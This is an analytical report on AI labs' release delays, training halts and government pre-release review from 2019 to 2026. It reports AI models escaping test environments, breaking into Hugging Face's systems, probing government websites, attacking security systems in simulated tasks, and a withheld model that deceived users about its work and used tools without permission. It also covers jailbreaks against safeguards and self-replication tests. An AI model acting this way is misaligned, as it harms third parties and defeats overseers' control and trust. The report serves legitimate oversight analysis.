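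The delay is easier to defend as a precedent. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in steps, and other developers also held back models. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that a staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. According to a retrospective by CSET, people in AI policy largely saw the delay as a useful precedent, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as hype.

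The precedent of staged release proved fragile when developers planned to eventually publish the weights. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by offering access through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Staged release also raised the problem of who should choose the early testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, so that testers would not fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

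### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. The company said in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had waited to better understand the model's capabilities, benefits and risks. The *GPT-4 System Card* also attributes the delay to "acceleration risk", OpenAI's term for the danger that a launch could push competitors to hurry and let their safety standards slip.

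More than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk and computer security helped test GPT-4. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and built classifiers to catch misuse. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. The security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at building attacks on them.

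The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the best-known outside test of GPT-4. It examined whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather money and other resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But ARC had only early versions and could not train them further for the task, as a determined misuser might try to do. The version that OpenAI released was also better in some of the respects that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to repeat the work on the final model before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. OpenAI's staff carried out adversarial tests of the launch version on March 10, four days before release.

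The seven months should not all be counted as a safety delay. GPT-4 had probably finished pretraining in August, but it was not yet a product. The later training that made it refuse dangerous requests also made it more accurate and better at following instructions, and a company indifferent to misuse would have wanted much of that work done anyway. Some members of the public were also using the model before its launch. On launch day, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot, open to a limited number of users since February, ran on GPT-4.

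OpenAI disclosed that it had recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI launched in March regardless, and the system card did not explain how the company had weighed their advice. No competitor had released a model of comparable strength by then, so OpenAI was not responding to a rival's launch, although it may well have expected one.

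Testers saw parts of this process, but nobody outside the company could confirm how OpenAI had used the time or why it stopped when it did. Even its directors may have had trouble confirming this. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, alleged that Sam Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). She did not tie the allegation to GPT-4, but if she is right, a published account of months of safety work deserves less trust when only the company's managers vouch for it.

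### The first Claude

Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 but did not sell it that year. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 statement, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research. It wrote that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems was smaller. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Claude became generally available in March 2023, close to a year after its training.

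Anthropic said it worried more about speeding up AI development than about what people might do with Claude. Development sped up anyway when a rival released its model first.

The company did not advertise this delay at the time, so it gained no publicity from it then. That makes the delay better evidence of sincere concern than the GPT-2 announcement was. But outsiders learned about the decision and the reasons for it afterwards, from the company that benefits from the story.

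In their CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI. They argued that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had launched a similarly capable product, had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Toner was still on OpenAI's board. In an email seen by the New York Times and quoted by Futurism, Altman told colleagues that he and Toner were not "on the same page on the damage of all this". The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over a leak of users' data, and Altman argued that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. His complaint concerned the harm to OpenAI and Toner's position as a director. A company may have good reason to object when a director criticises it in public, but whether the comparison was fair is a separate question.

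There are better reasons to doubt the comparison. Anthropic was a small research company in 2022, and it may have lacked the computers, staff or inclination to run a mass-market product. It also probably did not expect to lose as much as it did. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei attributed the lost lead in consumer AI to restraint, but ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI. How much a delay reveals about a company's motives depends on the loss the company expected when it decided, so a larger loss that nobody foresaw adds little evidence. CSET acknowledged a version of this problem in its report's summary, warning that signals can be costly by accident.

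The delay may not have prevented the race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), for The Atlantic, that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to hurry ChatGPT's release. If so, Claude added to the competitive pressure before any customer had used it. Anthropic could still fairly argue that releasing Claude earlier would have added more.

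### OpenAI's open-weight model

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 5, 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes. It had postponed the release twice that summer. In June, Altman said the model would miss its planned date that month because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On July 11, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without setting a new date. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and pointed out that it could not take the weights back once they were out. The second postponement lasted about three weeks.

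Only the July postponement was therefore a safety delay by OpenAI's own account. Its reason was a good one, since anyone can train the refusals out of a model with published weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger gpt-oss model could become by deliberately training it to be as capable as possible at biological and cyberattack tasks. Even then, it did worse than o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service, which the company had placed below the High threshold of its Preparedness Framework in both areas. Compared with other published models, gpt-oss might advance biological capabilities slightly, but not substantially.

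Because the weights are public, an outside laboratory with enough computing power can repeat experiments of this kind, which nobody could do with GPT-4. Repeating them would test OpenAI's conclusion about the danger, but it would not show what the company did in those three weeks or whether it would have launched in July without the safety concern.

Chinese developers were leading in open models at the time. DeepSeek had published R1 in January, and Moonshot AI published the very large Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the second postponement. OpenAI might have wanted time to see how its own model compared, and nothing it published rules that out. It also had little to lose by waiting, because gpt-oss would be free to download and its paid products stayed on sale.

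Kimi K2 and its competitors also made the release easier to justify. OpenAI based part of its argument on what other developers had already published, much as it had in 2019, when replications weakened the case for withholding GPT-2. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

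### What four cases can support

The developer decided when to end each of these delays, and none ended because an outside body had confirmed that the model was safe. In three of the four cases, a comparable or stronger model from someone else was already public.

It is much harder to judge whether the delays prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was always small. The closest thing to a comparison is the Brown students' model, which anyone could download from late August 2019. OpenAI reported in November that it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests that holding back its own version from late August until then prevented little harm. But the students' model was far less famous, and its release doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released its own version in February.

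The sample is also selective, because these cases are on record only because the companies chose to talk about them. It leaves out developers that held a model for three months without saying so, and those that considered a delay and decided against it. Four cases from two companies, one founded by former employees of the other, also can't show how often careless developers delay.

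## The delays and pauses of 2026

The public learned of the delays to GPT-4 and the first Claude only after they had ended. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced most of their delays before the delays ended, and usually said what they were waiting for. When a company publishes enough information, outsiders can therefore compare its stated condition for ending a delay with what it did next.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

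In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its skill at hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the organisations that received it were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

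For about two months, only organisations that Anthropic had chosen could use a Claude model of this class. In June, Anthropic released a closely related model with more protection. This did not cut short a promised delay, because Anthropic had not intended to release Mythos Preview itself.

A restricted release of this kind is supposed to let defenders repair their software before attackers have equally good tools. Whether two months was enough depends on how many flaws defenders found and fixed in that time. The launch of Fable 5 seems to have depended instead on whether Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough. The safeguards could have been ready while much of the world's software was still unrepaired, or vice versa.

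### OpenAI's first training halt

According to Johnson, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers escaped from their test environments over the summer. In July, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later.

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the tasks one at a time to decide which could resume. It used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI described these steps on August 18, and Fortune (2026) reported the same day that other research and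 work on customer products had continued.

OpenAI gave no start or end date for the two-week halt. A later Associated Press report, Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), placed it in July. It was probably over by August 18, because OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) nevertheless reported that the company "is pausing some model work", which was true of other work. A significant number of research tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

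OpenAI said it would restart the large run only after training and testing at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on August 28, ten days after publishing that condition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed the restart on September 1 and mentioned that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

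OpenAI's explanation for restarting the run does not quite match the condition it had set. In August, it had asked for more evidence that its models were aligned. In September, it wrote that it had restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and that it had been raising the standard for the training environment. A secure environment limits the damage a badly behaved model can do, but it is not evidence that the model behaves well. OpenAI published encouraging alignment results in the same post, but they were for Astra, and the postponed runs were for future versions of it. The company may well have had the evidence it wanted, but readers cannot tell from the two posts.

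### Slowing Astra

OpenAI's concern about Astra was separate from the break-in, which the company said did not involve the model. On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded from tests over the preceding few days that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it made this public the next day. It paused the internal work that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place.

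Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. That is true only if Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview four months earlier does not count. Anthropic had withheld a finished model from the public because of its hacking ability, whereas OpenAI also slowed development. OpenAI still planned to release Astra eventually, according to Axios, so outsiders were still waiting for a date and a description of the safeguards.

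Both arrived within four weeks. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

It may look odd that a company slows a model because it might be dangerous, confirms that it is, and then launches it. But the Preparedness Framework does not forbid the release of a Critical model. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. The company published some of the test results behind this judgment:

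| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden hacking requests refused when users try to get round the restrictions | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of simulated tasks in which the model tried to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem | 56% | 0% |

OpenAI based the simulated tasks on the Hugging Face incident and ran them without the safeguards that protect its products. The improvement on both tests is large, but Astra still complied with about one in twelve forbidden requests on the first test, and OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch what the model let through. The framework sets no passing threshold, so a reader who accepted every number could still disagree with the decision to launch but could not show that OpenAI had broken its own rule.

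Access to the strongest hacking abilities remained narrower. OpenAI first gave them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) added that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the model itself would go only to businesses at first, and compared this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The comparison is misleading if it suggests that the public had no access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also reported that only the cyber capabilities were restricted.

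Astra launched 27 days after the August 7 announcement, but the length of the delay is unknown. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but none of its posts in August or on September 1 gave its original target launch date. On August 7, the company had only just run the tests that raised concern, and a model at that stage normally needs some weeks of further testing anyway. The delay could have been most of the 27 days or only a few of them.

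Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in August that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. That description fits OpenAI's conduct that week, when it acted on its suspicion overnight. It is harder to assess whether the description also fits the launch four weeks later.

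### The September halt

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Hours later it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Condon reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as AI developed and other problems came up.

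A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training after a research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI named this event, which happened inside its own research systems, as the trigger. Anyone following the news at the time of the halt would have connected it with the government websites, and the summer incidents may also have contributed to the decision.

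Training resumed on October 1, six days after the announcement, but OpenAI did not disclose this until October 23. For those three weeks, people who relied on the September statement could have believed that OpenAI's most advanced training was still on hold.

A short halt can still be substantive. OpenAI tightened its security and barred internet access during training. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other programs use. Brotli's developers have since published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions, so outsiders can confirm that at least this part of the exercise found a real problem.

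The day before the announcement, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

### What became of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, while training was still halted, OpenAI also decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

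Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. However, it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report reprinted by Japan Today.

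Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had postponed the model or cancelled it. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, and CBS News' headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, also suggested a delay. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, followed the Journal in treating it as a cancellation. The Journal also reported that OpenAI would instead work on the safety of future, more capable models.

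Later events support the Journal's account. OpenAI's next Astra model was GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17 with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday use. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor, and OpenAI compared the new model's performance and prices with GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI appears never to have released GPT-6.1 Astra to customers. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists prices for a GPT-6.1 Sol, however, so OpenAI had withheld the strongest model of that generation and sold a smaller one.

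Customers got GPT-6.1 Astra's successor roughly two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October launch. In the meantime, they could use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old when OpenAI made the decision. OpenAI therefore gave up less than it would have by abandoning its only competitive product.

Even so, this is probably the most informative of OpenAI's acts in 2026. There is little doubt that OpenAI gave something up, because the launch was close and reporters could name the planned month. The stated reason was also unflattering. A company that delays a model because it is too good at hacking advertises the model's power, whereas OpenAI had to admit that months of work had produced a model more deceptive than the one already on sale. The timing gives some reason for doubt, since AI executives were due at the White House the next day and OpenAI was holding its annual developer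 conference. A company hoping to look responsible in Washington had a motive to publicise the decision that week, but that motive explains the publicity better than the decision to give up a launch.

The withheld model's faults were measurable, so OpenAI could have shown whether it had fixed them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception" and another on the company's own use of the new models. Outsiders can judge the improvement only if OpenAI publishes the withheld model's scores on the same tests. Without those scores, they know that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but they don't know by what margin each passed or failed, or whether the standard changed between September and November.

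### The four parts of Anthropic's announcement

Amodei's November essay contained four separate measures, which affect different people for different periods.

| Measure | For how long | Who has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress | Staff building that model |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers | Customers and the public |
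| Limited internal use of one frontier model | While Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls | Anthropic's own staff |
| Wait before using a new model in capabilities research | 14 days for each model that "advances the frontier" | Researchers working on later models |

The six weeks apply only to pretraining. The measures must involve at least two models, because staff cannot use a model whose training has not begun.

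Anthropic wanted the extra time before pretraining mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Stopping is easier at this stage because staff, customers and investors are not yet waiting for a finished model. The delay does not by itself fix any weaknesses in the security around Anthropic's existing models.

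The pause in releases has a narrower purpose. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed some launches because it found that its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, fell below the standard that more capable models require. This implies that Anthropic had at least one model finished or nearly finished. The pause covers only new frontier models, so Anthropic kept selling its existing ones. These included Claude Fable 5.2, a strong rival model with which OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

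Amodei did not name the model whose internal use Anthropic had limited. Of the four measures, that limit and the 14-day wait deal most directly with the danger a powerful model poses before release. The limit covered the staff's general use of one model, while the 14-day wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers can presumably use the new model for safety work during those two weeks, and can keep using older models for anything.

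Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait does little to slow development, since developers usually take much longer than two weeks to build a new model. It could be more useful as a routine that gives staff a fixed period to notice problems before the model begins to influence its successors, without anyone having to argue for a pause each time.

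Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He argued instead for going more slowly through the most dangerous stretch. The four measures in his essay will seem modest to critics who think the technology is too dangerous to build and unnecessary to those who think the danger is exaggerated, but both groups can accept that the measures are real.

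### Before and after an incident

All of these delays came from two companies. Johnson named Google and Meta in connection with the summer's escapes but described no delay by either. This is weak evidence that they made none, because a developer can hold back a model without announcing it.

OpenAI halted training twice, each time after something had gone wrong. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has to find out what happened while customers and lawmakers watch, however much it cares about safety. Careless developers would probably stop too, at least for a while, so the halts are only weak evidence of OpenAI's caution. The reason for the summer halt is at least easy to believe, because the break-in had a victim outside the company. The incident that triggered the September halt happened on OpenAI's own systems, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's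 account.

Anthropic had no comparable event to cite. Amodei says that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the training delay. If he is right, a careless developer in the same position would have started training in November, so the delay is better evidence of care than either of OpenAI's halts. But because there was no incident, outsiders have nothing to check the explanation against.

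The absence of an incident does not rule out an outside cause for Anthropic's slowdown. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its first halt, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios. Over the next three and a half months, OpenAI stopped training again and withheld a model, and the United States held a midterm election that Johnson described as partly a backlash against AI. METR also estimated, as Ortutay reported, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Any of these developments could have persuaded Anthropic's leaders that their old standard was too low, though some could also have persuaded a less sincere company that it was a good time to be seen slowing down.

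OpenAI's decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra followed test results, not accidents. Outsiders might never have learned of those results if OpenAI had kept quiet and launched on schedule, so the decisions count in the company's favour. Constantin pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the Astra announcement, so the company was already under scrutiny. Even so, it could have tightened security without telling anyone what it suspected about the new model.

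OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an internal trial of a model that worked on difficult problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended staff access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

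If so, even a careful company will sometimes have to stop after something has gone wrong, and it is fairer to judge the company by how early it notices the problem. In the internal trial, OpenAI noticed while only some of its staff were using the model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found out a week after its agents had broken into another company.

### Who can tell when a pause is over

Outsiders can see when a model is released, but they depend on the developer to report when a training run stops or restarts. How long developers took to report these events varied a good deal.

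| Event | When it happened | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training halt, of two weeks | July or August | August 18 |
| OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might be Critical | August 6 | August 7 |
| Restart of OpenAI's large run | August 28 | September 1 |
| End of OpenAI's second training halt | October 1 | October 23 |
| Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining | By November 30 | November 30 |

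The 22-day gap in October matters most. A company that announces a halt immediately but waits three weeks to announce that training has resumed gets public credit for pausing while it trains as usual. OpenAI may have had a harmless reason for waiting, such as giving Brotli's developers time to fix the flaw before anyone wrote about it. But it could have announced the restart on October 1 and kept the flaw secret.

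The conditions were mostly for the developer to interpret. OpenAI would resume training when it was "confident" in additional safeguards, and Anthropic will begin pretraining when it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Nobody outside either company could show that such a condition had not been met. This vagueness is partly defensible. Developers often cannot specify in advance what a safeguard must do, because they are still finding out what the model can do. A detailed account of unfixed weaknesses would also help attackers, and a rigid numerical target might tempt staff to improve the score without improving safety.

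Anthropic's condition for resuming general releases is somewhat easier to check than the others. Once the company launches another frontier model, outside researchers can try to get past the new model's classifiers and compare the results with their attempts on Claude Fable 5.2. These tests would show whether the classifiers had improved, but researchers could tell whether they met Anthropic's standard only if the company published it. If the classifiers were no better than the old ones, outsiders could see that Anthropic had broken its word.

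Outsiders cannot check the 14-day wait, because it begins when Anthropic finishes training a model and ends when researchers start using that model in their work, and both dates are internal. Evaluators placed inside the company might be able to confirm them. The pretraining delay has the same problem. In January, Anthropic can start training or extend the delay, and the public will learn which it chose only when the company announces it or somebody leaks it.

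## What governments were told and shown before release

Government officials can sometimes check things the public has to take on trust, such as how easily a model's safeguards fail. How much they learn depends on whether the developer only briefs them, lets them test the model, or waits for their answer before launching it. In 2026, American developers did all three, sometimes unwillingly.

### Promises and tests before 2026

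In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release and share information about risks with governments. They kept these promises unevenly. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made more specific agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute evaluate their models before and after release. Britain's AI Safety Institute tested some of the same models.

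The two institutes' first joint report, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. The institutes tested how much the model could help with biological research, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) that were already public. The institutes described their testing period as limited and did not report any changes Anthropic had made in response to the findings.

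The launch was defensible because jailbreaks also worked on other leading models and this one was far less capable than the models of 2026. But in the report, two governments put their names to an unflattering finding, and that finding carries more weight than a developer's own account of its tests.

A test had a clearer effect in 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI, the American institute's successor, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had access to ChatGPT Agent before launch but found the flaws only after the product was released.

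*‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some on unreleased models. According to *U.S. to evaluate upcoming models*, the administration did not disclose the terms of its agreements with developers or what it would do if a model tested badly.

In June, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman recounts, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect. Testing continued, but the public lost its best chance of learning what the testers had found.

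### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to set up a review system. The order followed alarm in Washington about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The agencies had to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

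- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order provides for government access up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, who would normally have it before the public does. Press reports often described the access as coming up to 30 days before public release instead. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave officials access for a single day would be following the text.

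Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. Tillipman says the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. Trump signed the shorter version twelve days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, called the change a minor win for the industry because most of what companies had complained about remained.

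The order focuses on hacking. It would not cover a model just because the model was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon or at deceiving its users. The order also does not require developers to fix anything officials find, or require officials to publish their results. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order also directed officials to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of infrastructure such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The administration is therefore both testing the models and helping to distribute them.

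The order does not let the government block a release. Its third section includes a disclaimer, limited to that section, that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

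On June 12, three days after Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, the company's closely related restricted model. According to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, the department cited reports that users could override Fable's guardrails and use the model to create cyber threats. It ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using the model and gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

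Anthropic could hardly have checked every user's nationality in that time, and it disabled the most powerful version of Fable. Forlini (2026) writes in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again.

Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough for a public launch, but officials overruled it within days. In 2024, government testers got past Claude's safeguards, but the model stayed on sale. The obvious difference is that by 2026 a jailbroken model could do much more damage.

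Two weeks later, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, while the administration built its testing framework, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. Altman reportedly spoke of approval "customer by customer", which fits Axios' version better. If OpenAI needed approval for each company, it was letting officials decide who could use its product, not just giving them notice.

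OpenAI openly disliked the arrangement. Altman introduced the limited launch on social media with the words "Bad news" and said the company had been planning open access. OpenAI also said it did not want the arrangement to become the long-term model. Additional testing followed, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. The broad launch was on July 9, 13 days after the limited one.

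These 13 days are weak evidence of how careful OpenAI is. Suppose careful developers would agree to such a request 95% of the time and careless ones 90% of the time, because both fear what happens to companies that refuse. If a developer agrees, an observer who thought it 50% likely to be careful should then raise that probability to only 51%.

Altman's complaint is more informative than the delay because it shows that OpenAI, left to itself, would have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. That does not make the company careless, since it had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening the model's safeguards, and officials let the broad launch go ahead less than two weeks later. But OpenAI cannot fairly claim the delay as its own restraint, and to its credit, it said at the time that the decision was the government's.

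The request is also some evidence about the model, though weaker than if officials had chosen GPT-5.6 from among many launches. They had just been alarmed over Fable 5 and were still writing their rules, so they might have asked for the same limits on whichever powerful model came next.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). On August 4, White House officials went through it with selected companies. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among them, but The Next Web, citing Semafor, reported that officials had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

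The White House said nothing publicly about the terms and did not plan to release them. They were still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 13, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the August briefings and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) has the fullest account.

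| | The June order | The framework, according to Axios' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | State-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, with no clear definition of either condition |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who decides | The NSA's director designates covered models | Several officials, not a single office, take part in the review |
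| State of the model | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Handling | Confidentiality, security and protection of trade secrets | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

ARC had access only to early versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI later launched a better one. Testing a nearly finished model avoids this problem, but officials who see a model only at the end have little time to get a fault fixed. By then, the developer's staff may also have been using the model for months.

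Axios did not specify whose employees would have limited access. If the limits apply only to government staff, they protect the company's secrets but do not address internal use. If they apply to the developer's own staff, they could help address internal use, and they are among the stricter measures in this field because the developer would have to restrict its own work on a model during the review.

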